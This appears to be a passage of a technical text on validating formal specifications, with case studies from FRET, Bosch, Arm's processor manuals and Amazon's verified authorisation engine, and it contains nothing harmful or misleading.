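| Specification pattern | It is always the case that if *moving* holds, *locked* holds | Whether the right facts are in the blanks | Requirements that fit no pattern |
| Structured English | The *controller* shall always satisfy if *moving* then *locked* | Each part of the sentence, with the help of diagrams and simulations | The reason for the requirement, and distinctions that the grammar cannot express |
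| Raw logic | □(*moving* → *locked*) | Very little without training | The original wording and the reason for it |

There is little good evidence for ranking these forms. Shahar Maoz of Tel Aviv University told the Dagstuhl seminar that temporal logic has a reputation for being hard to read and write correctly, but that there is very little research on whether patterns are easier to learn or more effective. FRET's supporters argue from experience. *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (2025) describes writing requirements directly in probabilistic temporal logic as often error-prone or beyond developers' skills. *FRETting about Requirements* (2021) reports an encouraging opinion, though from only one industrial partner, who found structured sentences for an aircraft engine controller "much more clear" than the originals.

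### One sentence through FRET

FRET's structured English, FRETish, has a slot for each part of a requirement. The *component* is the part of the system that must act, and the *response* is what it must achieve. Three slots are optional. The *scope* limits the requirement to a mode such as landing, the *condition* triggers it, and the *timing* gives the moment or period for the response. In the 2022 version, the choices for scope, condition and timing combine into 8 × 2 × 10 = 160 templates, each with its own formula.

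Pressburger starts with the sentence "the altitude hold autopilot shall maintain altitude whenever altitude hold is selected" and writes it in FRETish three times. The table below uses shortened names, where *s* means the pilot has selected altitude hold, *m* means the autopilot maintains altitude, and *c* means the aircraft is in cruising mode. The formulas use the operators introduced earlier and are simpler than FRET's own output.

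| Draft | FRETish | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | if *s* the autopilot shall always satisfy *m* | □(*s* → □*m*) |
| 2 | the autopilot shall always satisfy if *s* then *m* | □(*s* → *m*) |
| 3 | when in *c* mode, the autopilot shall always satisfy if *s* then *m* | □(*c* → (*s* → *m*)) |

Under the first draft, once the pilot has selected altitude hold, the autopilot must maintain altitude forever, even after the pilot switches it off to land. The draft looks like a faithful copy of the original sentence, but a FRETish condition triggers the response when it becomes true, and "always" then means from that moment on. The second draft ends the obligation when the pilot deselects altitude hold. The third applies only during cruise, a restriction that isn't in the original sentence, so a pilot has to say whether it is an improvement.

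FRET presents each draft in words, as a diagram and in a simulator, so the pilot can judge it without reading the formula. *A Compositional Proof Framework for FRETish Requirements* (Conrad, Titolo and colleagues, 2022) gave the language a rigorous mathematical definition, to ensure that the generated formulas mean what the FRETish sentences mean. This guards against errors in translating FRETish into logic, but the pilot's problem arose earlier, in writing the FRETish sentence.

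Omitted slots can also mislead a reader. One requirement for the engine controller says that under sensor faults, while tracking the pilot's commands, the controller shall satisfy its control objectives. The timing slot is empty, and Farrell and colleagues note that FRET then uses "eventually", which sets no deadline. A reader could easily assume instead that the controller must satisfy its objectives throughout the fault.

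### A robot that helps people dress

*Plenty to FRET About* (Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent FRET study, shows how much a domain expert may have to contribute. It formalised 146 requirements for a robot that helps people dress. A domain expert first read all the requirements and explained their context. Two researchers translated them, and then the domain expert checked every result against the intended behaviour while a FRET expert checked the formalisation. The process took ten weeks and included about ten hours of discussion with the domain expert, or roughly four minutes per requirement. The study reports the time spent but doesn't measure the benefit of this kind of review, because the researchers didn't record how many ambiguities they discussed or how the drafts changed.

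The 146 sentences became 117 distinct FRETish requirements. Some sentences contained several demands, and some demands appeared in more than one sentence. Vague words became numbers based on the domain expert's experience of dressing experiments in the laboratory. A "high level of accuracy" in detecting potential collisions became a probability of at least 0.9, so a robot that misses one potential collision in ten can meet the specification.

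Corrective action "in a timely manner" became action within 30 seconds. In the formula that FRET generated, the obligation starts when the need for correction arises, and one corrective action satisfies it. If that action fails and the need persists, no further action is required. A physiotherapist might well object to this, or to the time limit, which allows someone's arm to stay stuck in a sleeve for 29 seconds.

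Formalising also erased the distinction between two requirements. The robot had to listen for the user's voice while giving spoken feedback, and it had to stop the feedback when the user spoke. Both became the same FRETish sentence, which requires the robot to stop talking once it has detected speech. A robot that never listens satisfies this, because it never detects any speech. Keeping the original sentence next to the formula therefore helps, and *Monitoring ROS2* (2022) shows that FRET's editor has a comments field that can hold it.

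### Who reviews what in aviation

Civil aviation has formal rules for such reviews. Developers normally obtain approval for aircraft software by following the standard DO-178C. If they use proofs as part of their evidence, they also follow its supplement DO-333, RTCA's *Formal Methods Supplement to DO-178C and DO-278A* (2011). *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context* (Brown, Delseny and colleagues, 2010) explained a draft of the supplement, and the published version kept the draft's main review tasks. *Transition from Requirements Review Checklist* (2022) cites DO-333 for questions about whether the formalisation and results are correct, the assumptions justified and the method appropriate.

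In the draft, a formula must be a *conservative* representation of the informal requirement, meaning that any system that satisfies the formula also does what the requirement asks. For example, "within 30 seconds" is a conservative version of "timely" only if everyone who asked for timely action would be satisfied with any response within that limit. Reviewers also have to examine *derived requirements*, which developers add during design and which don't follow directly from a higher-level requirement. A proof can show that the code meets a derived requirement, but not that there is a good reason for the requirement.

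Brown and colleagues specify what reviewers must establish but not which profession they should come from. The last column of the table below names people who know enough to answer each question.

| Item | What the reviewer has to confirm | Suitable reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | It is a conservative version of the sentence | A domain expert and a formal-methods engineer, working together |
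| Assumption | The evidence supports it in the conditions of actual use | A domain expert other than its owner |
| Derived requirement | It has a good reason and causes no harm elsewhere | A safety engineer |
| Proof result | The tool proved the listed property, and someone has explained any unexpected result | A second verification engineer |
| Method and tool | The method never reports a false property as true, and it suits the problem | A formal-methods specialist |

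NASA recommends a similar mix of people for validating its own requirements, including the customer, the developer, the author of the requirements and specialist reviewers, because each sees the requirements from a different perspective.

Reviewers may also have to be independent. LDRA's *Safety Assurance Through Independent Verification*, a white paper from a company that sells testing tools, describes independence as review by people who did not help develop the item. Independence matters most at levels A and B, where a software failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. In the dressing study, two experts checked every requirement, but this would not meet the standard because the domain expert had supplied figures such as the 30 seconds from experience and then checked the requirements that contained them.

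A certifier looks for records of all this: a link from each requirement to its formula and proof, the result of each review, and a justification for every assumption. The certifier also expects some conventional tests. If no test reaches a piece of code, someone may have forgotten to write a requirement for it. A proof does not reveal this omission, even though it covers each stated requirement completely. The draft therefore asked teams to show that their requirements specify an output for every input condition, and the input conditions for every output. Teams that could not show this had to go back to measuring which code the tests reach. But the A320's rule for its thrust reversers would have passed this check, because it specified an output for every combination of switches.

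Teams should revalidate requirements when they change, and NASA lists the failure to do so among common problems. A change to one requirement can also affect another. In the dressing study, one requirement contained the text of another, and FRET had no way to link them, so an edit to one could require the same edit and a new review for the other. Teams should also review an assumption again when its monitor raises an alarm, when someone changes the unverified code behind it, or when the system moves to a new setting. For example, the assumption that a nurse will arrive within two minutes fails if a hospital sends the infusion pump home with patients.

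The rules leave the hardest decisions to the reviewers. The draft sets no threshold for how much evidence justifies an assumption, and Brown and colleagues concede that it may be difficult to show that a formula is conservative if its meaning is too far from that of the original sentence. NASA expected developers to need more guidance than DO-333 offers, so it commissioned worked examples. The resulting *DO-333 Case Studies*, by Cofer and Miller, applies three kinds of formal method to a flight guidance system.

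These reviews can also miss an assumption because someone relied on it at an earlier stage of design. Under DO-178C, software developers get their starting requirements from the engineers who design the wider system. Suppose those engineers ask for software that unlocks the reversers when both shock absorbers are compressed. The developers can prove that their code does this without assuming anything about runways, so the assumption that failed at Warsaw would not appear in their register.

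## Checks to run before asking an expert

A program can find some bad specifications without knowing what anyone needs, and looking for the same errors by hand would waste a pilot's or pharmacist's time. The order of the checks matters because a specification that fails an early check can pass a later one for no good reason.

| Check | Question | What the tool needs besides the specification |
|---|---|---|
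| Consistency | Can all the statements hold together? | Nothing |
| Realisability | Can some system satisfy them whatever its surroundings do? | A list of which variables are inputs and which are outputs |
| Vacuity | Does every part of each statement make a difference? | A model of the system, or the other requirements |
| Mutation and coverage | Does the specification reject damaged systems? | A program or model that passes verification |

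### Consistency

A set of statements is consistent if at least one behaviour satisfies all of them. The tool joins the statements with "and" and has a solver search for such a behaviour. If no such behaviour exists, no system can meet the specification, and somebody has to change or drop a statement. If the contradiction is among the assumptions, the verifier can prove anything. The car industry's safety standard, ISO 26262, makes consistency mandatory for requirements, according to *A Consistency Analysis Method for Traffic Sequence Charts* (2024).

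A quick way to look for contradictory assumptions in Dafny is to add "assert false" at a point the program should be able to reach. The verifier should reject it. If the verifier proves it, the assumptions at that point contradict each other. Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026), in *DafnyCert*, use this as a safety check in their own tool, but warn that a rejection doesn't guarantee that the assumptions are consistent, because the solver may have missed the contradiction.

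Plain contradictions seem to be rare in requirements that people have already reviewed. In *Formalization and Analysis of Real-Time Requirements*, Post and Hoenicke (2012) used a tool to check 16 sets of requirements for car components at Bosch. Fourteen were consistent, and the tool ran out of memory on the other two. They guess that the manual reviews had caught any contradictions.

Another reason is that consistency is easy to achieve. In their example, two requirements seem to contradict each other. One requires a test of the car's infrared lamps to last at least 5 seconds once it begins, and the other requires it to last at most 3 seconds. Read literally, the two are consistent, because a car in which nobody starts the test violates neither. Most requirements contain an "if", so a consistency check can satisfy them all with a behaviour in which nothing happens.

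### Realisability

A specification is realisable if some system can satisfy it whatever its surroundings do. When a tool checks consistency, it may choose the events in the outside world as well as the system's responses, but a real controller can choose only its responses. Suppose the train doors have an emergency handle, and the specification contains two rules:

- If the train is moving, the lock is on.
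- If a passenger is pulling the handle, the lock is off.

The rules are consistent because passengers might never pull the handle while the train is moving, but they aren't realisable because a passenger can.

A tool can check whether a specification is realisable by treating it as a game between the system and its surroundings. It marks every state that violates a rule. Then it marks every state from which the surroundings can force the system into a marked state on the next turn, and repeats this step until it finds no more. If the starting state ends up marked, the specification is unrealisable, and the tool can show which inputs force a violation. Rules that something must eventually happen need a more elaborate version of the game. The system must also respond without knowing future inputs. A rule that the lock comes on one second before the train starts to move could hold on any particular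 journey, but a door controller that gets no warning of departures cannot guarantee it.

If the check fails, either the requirements conflict or an assumption about the surroundings is missing. An engineer could make the check pass by assuming that nobody pulls the handle while the train is moving. This is a claim about passengers, so it belongs in the assumption register, where a railway engineer would probably reject it. The railway engineer should also decide which of the two rules takes priority. Passing the check does not show that the assumptions are true, or that the requirements are complete, since a specification with no rules would also pass.

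The same problem can arise for a program that runs once and returns a result. Silva and colleagues call such a program's contract (its preconditions and postconditions) *infeasible* if some valid input has no permitted output. For example, a contract that requires the result to be an element of the input list is infeasible if its precondition allows an empty list.

### Timing conflicts at Bosch

Post and Hoenicke also ran a related check, for what they call *rt-inconsistency* (the "rt" stands for real-time). A set of requirements has this defect if events can obey every rule up to some moment and then have no way to continue without breaking one. Their example again involves the infrared lamps:

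- If the test signal is on, the lamps come on within 10 seconds.
- If the test signal is on, the lamps stay off for at least 6 seconds.

Suppose the signal is on from second 4 to second 10. The lamps must be on by second 14, 10 seconds after the signal starts, but must stay off until second 16, 6 seconds after it ends. These requirements conflict only when the signal lasts more than four seconds, so a reader who pictures a brief signal or a tester who tries only brief ones will not notice the problem.

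This check does not distinguish inputs from outputs, so it cannot replace a realisability check. It would miss the conflict over the emergency handle because pulling the handle on a moving train breaks a rule immediately, so events never obey all the rules and then get stuck.

Seven of the 16 requirement sets at Bosch had timing conflicts, and manual review had missed all of them. Fixing them took up to ten rounds, because each repair could leave or create another conflict. In one set of ten requirements, the team deleted two, changed five and added seven.

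*Scalable Analysis of Real-Time Requirements* (Langenfeld, Dietsch and colleagues, 2019) gives the most detailed industrial figures, from a later study at Bosch. A tool checked the specifications of ten devices, with 26 to 701 requirements each and 1,833 in total. It reported 300 timing conflicts and nine vacuous requirements. Bosch classified 100 of these results as major issues, even though people had already reviewed the requirements several times. The other results had not yet been classified, because newer requirements had already replaced the ones involved. The tool considered timed requirements only two at a time, so it could have missed conflicts among three or more.

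A failed check can point to an error in the requirement or in its formal version. Nearly 70 percent of the findings, including typos, duplicates and questions that came up along the way, led to a correction in the requirements, and the rest led to a correction in the formal version. Someone who knows both has to look at each finding before it goes to an expert.

Engineers also need practice reading the results. In the earlier study, they understood the verdicts without training but had trouble with the sequences of events showing how a conflict arises. Post and Hoenicke recommended that only a trained requirements engineer run the checks.

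### Vacuity

One way to remove a conflict is to rule out the events that cause it. Langenfeld and colleagues resolve a similar conflict by adding a rule that after one event, the other cannot occur for at least five time units. If such a rule is too strict, it also rules out the situation the requirement covers, and the requirement then passes vacuously.

Suppose a memory controller has to satisfy □(request → ◇grant), meaning that a grant eventually follows every request. The engineer assumes that clients send requests only when the controller is ready, and adds □(request → ready) to the model. In the model, *ready* is false until a start-up signal arrives, but the engineer forgot to include that signal, so *ready* stays false and no client ever sends a request. The model checker finds no ungranted request and reports that the property holds, as it would even if the controller never granted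 anything.

A vacuity check replaces part of the formula and runs the model checker again. Here it replaces ◇grant with *false*:

□(request → false)

This formula means that there is never a request. It should fail, because a useful model contains requests, but in this model it holds. *False* is the hardest condition to satisfy, so the formula would also hold with any other replacement for ◇grant, which means that grants don't affect the result. Once the engineer adds the start-up signal, the altered formula fails, and the model checker returns a trace that leads to a request. If the original property still holds, a grant must follow, so the engineer can extend the trace into an example of a request being granted.

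The tool repeats this for the other parts of the formula, replacing each with *true* or *false*, whichever makes the formula harder to satisfy. For *request*, this gives □(true → ◇grant), which requires grants to keep coming whether or not anyone asks. If the controller gives every client a turn in rotation, the altered formula holds, so the tool reports that requests make no difference. The report is correct, but the design may still be good.

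The best-known figure on how often vacuity occurs comes from IBM's research laboratory in Haifa. Beer, Ben-David and colleagues, who worked on hardware verification there, reported in 1997 that typically 20 percent of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new design. They wrote that vacuous passes "always point to a real problem", which could be in the design, the specification or the model of the environment. The report summarizes one laboratory's experience and is not a controlled study. The "always" is also hard to reconcile with *A Framework for Ranking Vacuity Results*, where Ben-David and Kupferman acknowledge that users find some vacuity results highly informative and others meaningless.

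At Bosch in 2019, nine of 1,833 requirements (about 0.5 percent) were vacuous. This doesn't show that vacuity has become rarer since 1997, because IBM's engineers were checking properties against new designs for the first time, whereas the Bosch requirements had been through several reviews and the tool compared them only with one another.

A requirement can be vacuous before there is any system to check. *Vacuous Real-time Requirements* (Post, Hoenicke and Podelski, 2011) defines a requirement as vacuous in a set if the other requirements make it equivalent to a simpler one. For example, "if A then B" is vacuous alongside "not A". The 2012 study found a real case in which one requirement was for the car to start regeneration within one time unit if the accelerator pedal is at 0 and the driver is braking. Another gave the pedal's value as "between 0 and 100", which someone had formalised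 as 0 < *pedal* < 100. This excludes 0, so the condition for regeneration could never arise. The fix was to state that the range includes its endpoints.

Passing a vacuity check shows only that each part of the formula matters in at least one behaviour. If the faulty assumption had blocked requests from nine of the memory controller's ten clients, requests from the tenth would have been enough to pass the check. Vacuity checks also don't show whether a formula is strict enough. For example, □(request → ◇grant) can pass even though it sets no deadline for the grant.

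### Mutation and coverage

Mutation checks can reveal that a specification is too weak. A tool takes a program that passes verification, makes a small change (such as replacing + with −, deleting a statement or returning 0), and runs the verifier again with the same specification. If the changed program, called a mutant, still passes but behaves differently from the original, the specification permits both behaviours, and at least one of them may be wrong.

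Suppose a function should return the maximum of a non-empty list *a* of *n* 32-bit integers. The result is a 64-bit integer, so adding 1 to the maximum cannot cause an overflow. The engineer writes this specification:

for all *i*, if 0 ≤ *i* < *n*, then *result* ≥ *a*[*i*]

The specification requires the result to be greater than or equal to every element in the list. The engineer tries it on four wrong programs and then adds a second clause requiring the result to be in the list.

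| Wrong program | Result for [2, 7, 5] | Verdict of "at least every element" | Verdict with "in the list" added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum plus one | 8 | Accepted | Rejected |
| Largest 32-bit integer | 2,147,483,647 | Accepted | Rejected |
| First element | 2 | Rejected | Rejected |
| Last element | 5 | Rejected | Rejected |

A specification accepts a program only if the program's result is allowed for every list, so one list with a disallowed result is enough to reject it. If a specification for finding the maximum requires only that the result be at least as large as every element, it also accepts programs that return the maximum plus one or the largest 32-bit integer. Requiring only that the result be in the list is not enough either, because a program could always return the first or last element.

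Together, the two clauses rule out any other mutant. If *r* and *s* are both permitted results for the same list, then *r* ≥ *s*, because *s* is in the list and *r* is at least as large as every element. For the same reason, *s* ≥ *r*, so *r* = *s*. Silva and colleagues call a specification *strong* if it permits exactly one output for every valid input, and *weak* if it permits more than one for some input. Their tool tries to prove that a specification is strong by calling the function twice on the same input and using Dafny to prove that the results are equal. Dafny uses only the contract when it reasons about a call, so the proof succeeds only if the contract fixes the result. To show that a specification is weak, the tool looks for a mutant that passes verification and an input on which its output differs from the original's.

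Silva and colleagues applied this technique to 3,910 Dafny methods from two collections of programming exercises, completing the cases that the tool couldn't settle. They found 3,323 of the specifications, or 85 percent, to be weak. One method calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is longer than a given distance. Its only postcondition was that the answer is not negative, so a program that always returns 0 passed, even though the correct answer for a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1 is 462. Industrial code may well have a different rate. A weak specification isn't necessarily a mistake, since people may be happy with any of several outputs, such as any order for appointments on the same day.

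*MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) studied a more varied set of 794 Dafny programs, including some from Amazon's cloud business. It generated 118,458 mutants, and the specifications rejected 82 percent of them on average. In one program that inserts a value into a search tree, the specification required the output to be a valid search tree but did not require it to contain the new value, so a function that returned the old tree unchanged would have passed.

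The surviving mutants take time to sort out. Amaral and colleagues examined 284 of them from 24 files:

- 77 revealed weak specifications, five in all.
- 157 turned out to be equivalent to the original program, so no specification could have told them apart by their results.
- 50 remained unclear.

An easy first check is to replace the whole body of the function with a default answer, such as 0 or an empty list, and see whether it still meets the specification. In a sample of 491 methods, Silva and colleagues found that this single change exposed 69 percent of the weak specifications and needed only 0.6 percent of the mutants (altered versions of the code).

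The percentage of rejected mutants is a poor measure of a specification's quality. Equivalent mutants lower it even if the specification is strong. It can also be too high, because a mutant that the postcondition allows may still fail verification if the proof's loop invariants no longer fit the changed code. DafnyCert had to fall back on this percentage for 324 methods. In that group, 61 of the 72 strong specifications had at least one surviving mutant, while 21 weak ones had none.

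Coverage checks look for parts of the system that the specification does not constrain. One kind, proof coverage, records which lines of code the proof relied on. If the proof never used a line, someone may be able to change it without the verifier reporting an error. This method is faster than testing thousands of mutants but less accurate. Silva and colleagues compared their tool, DafnyCert, with ProofPulse, which uses proof coverage. ProofPulse took 4 hours of computing time and DafnyCert took 58, but ProofPulse's verdicts had a correlation of 0.49 with the correct ones, compared with 0.90 for DafnyCert's.

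If proofs about whole programs are too difficult, a team can check individual results. *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a specification accepts known correct outputs and rejects wrong ones produced by mutants. Failing to prove that the specification accepts a correct output is inconclusive, but proving that it accepts a wrong one shows that it is too weak. Someone must supply the correct outputs, so the method already uses some knowledge of the requirement.

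### Why a specification can pass every check and still be wrong

These checks compare a specification with itself, with a model or with a program, but not with the requirement, so a wrong specification can pass them. Suppose a programmer misreads "maximum" as "minimum" and writes a program that returns the smallest element of a list, with a specification that the result is in the list and no larger than any element. The specification is consistent, realisable and strong, and mutation checks will confirm that it rejects every program that returns anything except the minimum. Silva and colleagues found a real example among their exercises, a specification that permitted exactly one output for each input, but that output didn't match the English description.

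A wrong number can also pass these checks. They would not have caught the error if someone had given the dressing robot 30 minutes for corrective action instead of 30 seconds.

The A320's thrust-reverser rule would also have passed these checks. It is consistent, and a simple circuit can implement it whatever the shock-absorber switches do. It isn't vacuous in any model where aircraft take off and land, because the switches go on and off. It also rejects any controller that responds differently to the switches. Tests against a running system could have missed the problem if they included only firm, level landings.

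## Testing a specification against the real system

If a system already exists, engineers can test its specification much as they would test a program. They make the specification *executable*, so that a computer can determine the output it requires for a given input. Then they run the specification and the real system on the same inputs and compare the outputs, a method called *differential testing*. This can catch errors that mutation checks miss. The programmer who misread "maximum" as "minimum" would discover the mistake on almost any list, because the existing system would return the largest element while the specification required the smallest.

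When the specification and the real system give different answers in a test, the specification may be wrong, the system may be wrong, or the requirement may allow both answers. The test can't show which, so someone who knows what the system is for has to decide.

### Arm's processor manuals

Arm designs processor architectures and licenses them to chip makers. An architecture defines what each machine instruction does, which memory a program may use and how the processor responds to faults. Anyone who wants to prove something about a chip or its software needs a correct description of the architecture.

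*Trustworthy Specifications of ARM v8-A and v8-M System Level Architecture* (Reid, 2016) describes a five-year project at Arm to turn its manuals into such a description. The manuals for two processor families, A-class for devices such as phones and M-class for microcontrollers, come to more than 6,000 pages. They include over 50,000 lines of "pseudocode", which looks like a program but could not be run as written. Correcting its grammar and type errors changed about 12 percent of the lines, though few of these errors would have confused a human reader. There were also larger gaps. Some places had a comment instead of code, and the basic cycle of fetching an instruction, executing it and moving on to the next was described only in English, in passages scattered through the manual.

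Arm already had a suite of programs for testing new processors, and each program prints whether it passed. Reid ran more than 11,000 of these programs on the specification for the 64-bit A-class architecture and 3,500 on the one for the M-class, treating each specification as if it were a processor. Even after optimisation, the A-class specification executed only about 5,000 instructions per second, so a single computer would take almost six days to run that suite's 2.5 billion instructions. The specifications eventually passed every test of individual instructions and at least 98 percent of the tests in each category of system behaviour. These figures exclude the tests of debugging features and of several processors working together, which make up just under half of the total.

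One failing test involved a contradiction between the manual's pseudocode and its English text. The test had originally matched the pseudocode, while Arm's reference simulator, a program that imitates a processor, matched the English. Someone noticed the disagreement and changed the test to match the simulator, which left the pseudocode at odds with the other three. Reid asked the architects, the people at Arm who design the architecture, and they told him that the pseudocode was right. Arm then corrected the English, the simulator and the test.

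Other disagreements arose because many M-class tests wrongly relied on behaviour that the architecture deliberately leaves open. A comparison with a processor under development seemed to reveal a bug in the processor, but Reid had misunderstood a rule that the architects had recently clarified. Random sequences of instructions exposed an error in the specification of an instruction that reports whether a program may access a memory address.

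### Proving rules from the manual's prose

Differential testing cannot find an error that the specification and the real system share. It also offers little protection against future mistakes, which Reid illustrates with a thought experiment in *Are natural language specifications useful?* Suppose ordinary programs must never read a certain protected register. The pseudocode does not contain this rule, only a check in each instruction that can read the register. If an architect adds a new instruction and forgets the check, the older tests will all still pass because none of them uses the new instruction.

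The English part of the manual does contain general rules of this kind. Reid (2017), in *Who guards the guards?*, restated some of them formally and tried to prove that the M-class pseudocode obeys them. One rule concerns *lockup*, a state in which the processor stops executing instructions because of a fault that it has no way to report. According to the manual, the processor can leave lockup only through a cold reset, a warm reset, entry to debug state or an exception (such as an interrupt) of higher priority. Reid's version amounts to this:

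if *LockedUp* changes from true to false, then *TakeColdReset* ran, or *TakeReset* ran, or *Halted* changed from false to true, or *ExceptionEntry* ran

The names come from the pseudocode. Reid kept the formal rule close to the English so that processor designers with no training in formal verification could compare the two. He left "of higher priority" out of this rule and covered it in a separate one.

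*Formal validation of the Arm v8-M specification* describes Reid's proofs. His tool turned about 15,000 lines of specification into a formula of roughly 500,000 lines for a solver. He wrote 38 *invariants*, which should be true at all times, and 23 rules about single steps such as leaving lockup. The solver first looks for a way to violate an invariant immediately after a cold reset. It then assumes that all the invariants hold and looks for a single step that breaks an invariant or a rule. If neither search finds a violation, the invariants and rules hold for as long as the processor runs.

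Translating the English was harder than it looked. The manual has another rule about what happens when an exception sends the processor into lockup, and most of its statements caused trouble:

| Statement in the rule | Result | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The record of pending and active exceptions does not change | False | This was true of the previous architecture, and nobody had updated the sentence |
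| The program counter becomes 0xEFFFFFFE | False | A debugger displays this value, which is always 4 less than the value a program reads |
| A certain status bit "is not set to 1" | Depends on the reading | "The bit becomes 0" is false, but "the bit keeps its old value" is true |
| A certain field becomes "unknown" | Untestable | An unknown field may have any value, including its old one |

When a sentence was ambiguous, Reid typically wrote down several readings, checked which the pseudocode satisfied, and asked the architects whether that was what they meant. If he hadn't asked, he would have interpreted each ambiguous sentence to fit the pseudocode, and couldn't have used it to find an error in the pseudocode.

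Reid also tried the method on a bug the architects already knew about. He asked them how they could tell it had occurred, without asking what it was. He used their answer to write a rule about what the processor saves when an exception interrupts it. The solver produced a counterexample, which the architects recognised as a possible symptom of the bug. The rule held after Reid applied their proposed correction.

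In all, Reid found 12 bugs in the formal part of the specification, two of them security bugs, and nine problems in the English part. The full account, which he reprinted in his thesis *Defining interfaces between hardware and software* (2019), describes the most serious bug. In a version of the architecture without security extensions, the processor should treat every memory access as non-secure, but the specification treated some as secure. Arm's other tests had kept the bugs out of its processors, but the bugs could have misled anyone who relied on the specification for a proof.

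The proofs were also incomplete. With the security extensions on, the solver proved 33 of the 38 invariants and 19 of the 23 rules. Two rules failed for reasons Reid had not yet found, and the solver ran out of time on the rest. Because every proof about a step assumes all the invariants, one false invariant could invalidate those proofs. Reid therefore treats the method as a way to find bugs and does not claim that it guarantees the rules hold.

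### Amazon's authorisation engine

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has an authorisation engine that decides whether to allow each request, based on policies customers write, such as one that lets Eve read the photos in her own folder. The engine protects more than 200 services and handles over a billion requests per second. Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues replaced it with a verified engine written in Dafny, as they describe in *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization*.

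The old engine, written in Java, had been in use for about a decade, and its maintainers found it increasingly difficult to make complex changes with confidence. They wanted a new engine that gave the same answers, so they first needed a specification of what the old one did. They read its code and its public and internal documentation, and expressed the behaviour as simple functions. The central one is short:

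- If any policy forbids the request, refuse it.
- Otherwise, if any policy allows the request, allow it.
- Otherwise, refuse it.

Much of the detail is in deciding whether a policy applies, for instance by checking whether a file's name begins with "photo-" and ends in ".jpg". The specification defines this matching in a few lines that are easy to read but can be extremely slow to run. The production engine uses longer but faster code, and Dafny proved that both always give the same result.

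The team began comparing the specification with the old engine long before the new engine was ready. They ran the old engine's tests on the specification, then used a *fuzzer*, a program that generates random inputs. Completely random requests were almost useless because they rarely match any policy, so the engine simply refuses them. The engineers therefore wrote generators that produce policies and requests that usually match. After about three person-months, the tests covered 83 percent of the instructions and 72 percent of the branches in the code. They had revealed 13 differences, and the team corrected the specification.

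Throughout 2023, the team also ran the new engine as a *shadow* on real traffic. The old engine decided each request while the new one calculated its own answer, and the system reported any difference. The team started with 0.1 percent of requests and raised the share to 100 percent as differences became rarer. The eighth and last version gave the same answer as the old engine on 10¹⁵ requests, equivalent to about twelve days of traffic at a billion requests per second. In early 2024, Amazon switched to the new engine and ran the old one as the shadow for a month. Amazon found no differences and turned the old engine off.

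Shadow testing revealed seven mismatches, all due to errors or omissions in the specification. One arose because the engineers had deliberately left milliseconds out of dates. A policy change can take seconds to spread through a worldwide cloud, so they thought nobody would need such precision. But the old engine kept milliseconds. Suppose a policy allows access before 12:00:00.500, and a request carries the time 12:00:00.200. The old engine allows the request. The new engine treats both times as 12:00:00 and denies it, because the request time is no longer before the cutoff. Other mismatches involved unusual wildcard patterns and the representation of Unicode text. The team fixed each mismatch by following the old engine's behavior.

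Agreement on 10¹⁵ requests is strong evidence that the engines match, though weaker than it sounds. If the requests were independent random samples, we could be 95 percent confident that the engines disagree on fewer than 3 in every 10¹⁵ requests. At a billion requests per second, that still allows one disagreement about every four days. Real requests are also far from independent, since the same programs send similar requests repeatedly.

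### Matching old behaviour or stating intended behaviour

Amazon's team treated the old engine's answer as correct in every disagreement, because customers had built their systems around its answers and some may depend even on the odd ones. As a result, the specification can inherit old bugs. For example, the old engine might treat a policy with an empty list of users as applying to everyone, and an engineer who reads the code might write the same rule into the specification. Both engines would then let everyone in, so comparing them would never reveal the problem, and the verifier would prove that the new engine follows the faulty rule.

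To guard against this, the team proved 52 *lemmas*, or small theorems, about the specification. These state what people expect of the engine, for example that a refusal in one policy overrides permission in any other. Chakarov and colleagues point out that a failed proof would have meant either that the specification was wrong or that the old engine behaved unexpectedly. But lemmas catch only mistakes that contradict something the team thought to state. In the imaginary example, the lemma about refusals would still hold.

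Arm could not use one system to decide what its specification should say, because the specification has to cover processors from more than 15 companies. Reid mentions a security hole in Xen, a program that runs several operating systems on one computer. The hole arose because Intel and AMD specified the same instruction differently. A specification copied from one company's processors would have been wrong for the other's.

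Cedar, a newer authorisation language from Amazon, had no older system to match. Its developers wrote an executable specification in Lean and proved its key properties. They then wrote the product by hand in another language and compared the two on random inputs.

| Project | What already existed | What settles a disagreement | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's engine | One engine in constant use | The old engine's answer | Old bugs become part of the specification |
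| Arm's manuals | Processors, a simulator and tests, which may disagree | The architects' judgment | The architects never considered the case |
| Cedar | No earlier version | The developers' judgment | The developers make the same mistake in both versions |

A team can also pursue both aims. It can first copy the old behaviour, so that replacing the system surprises no one, and then correct the specification one rule at a time. For each correction, the team can replay recorded requests to see whose access would change, and a security engineer can review those cases before approving the correction.

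### What validation costs

Testing and validation took about a third of the effort in Amazon's four-year project. Another third went into the specification, the proofs and the new engine, and the rest into a tool that translates Dafny into readable Java.

Chechik and colleagues report that 62 percent of the code in Pamela Zave's network model serves validation. That is about 1.6 lines of checks for every line of the model itself. The ratio is another indication of how much work validation takes, though it counts code rather than hours and comes from one model whose author cares a great deal about validation.

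*A Formal Model of Compositional Network Architecture* (2023) documents a model of how networks in general can be built and combined, so there is no single system to run it against. The model uses Alloy, a language with a tool that searches for examples satisfying a set of constraints. The validation code describes common network layouts, and the tool searches for an example of each. If it finds none, the model usually contains a mistake, such as a constraint so strict that it excludes real networks. If it finds one, a person checks whether the example looks right.

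The documentation also shows how a definition can go wrong without containing any contradiction. Four devices form a chain, A–B–C–D, and forward packets from left to right. The model has to define which devices a packet can reach from which others. An early draft considers only paths in which some device forwards the packet from one link to another:

- Early draft: A reaches C and D, and B reaches D.
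- Next draft: A reaches B, C and D, B reaches C and D, and C reaches D.

The early draft leaves out neighbours, because a packet needs only one link to reach them. Anyone who has set up a network can see from the list that A should reach B, without reading the formula. The next draft gives the right list for this chain but is too broad in general, because it counts a neighbour as reachable even by packets that the neighbour would discard.

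### Systems that do not exist yet and events that nobody recorded

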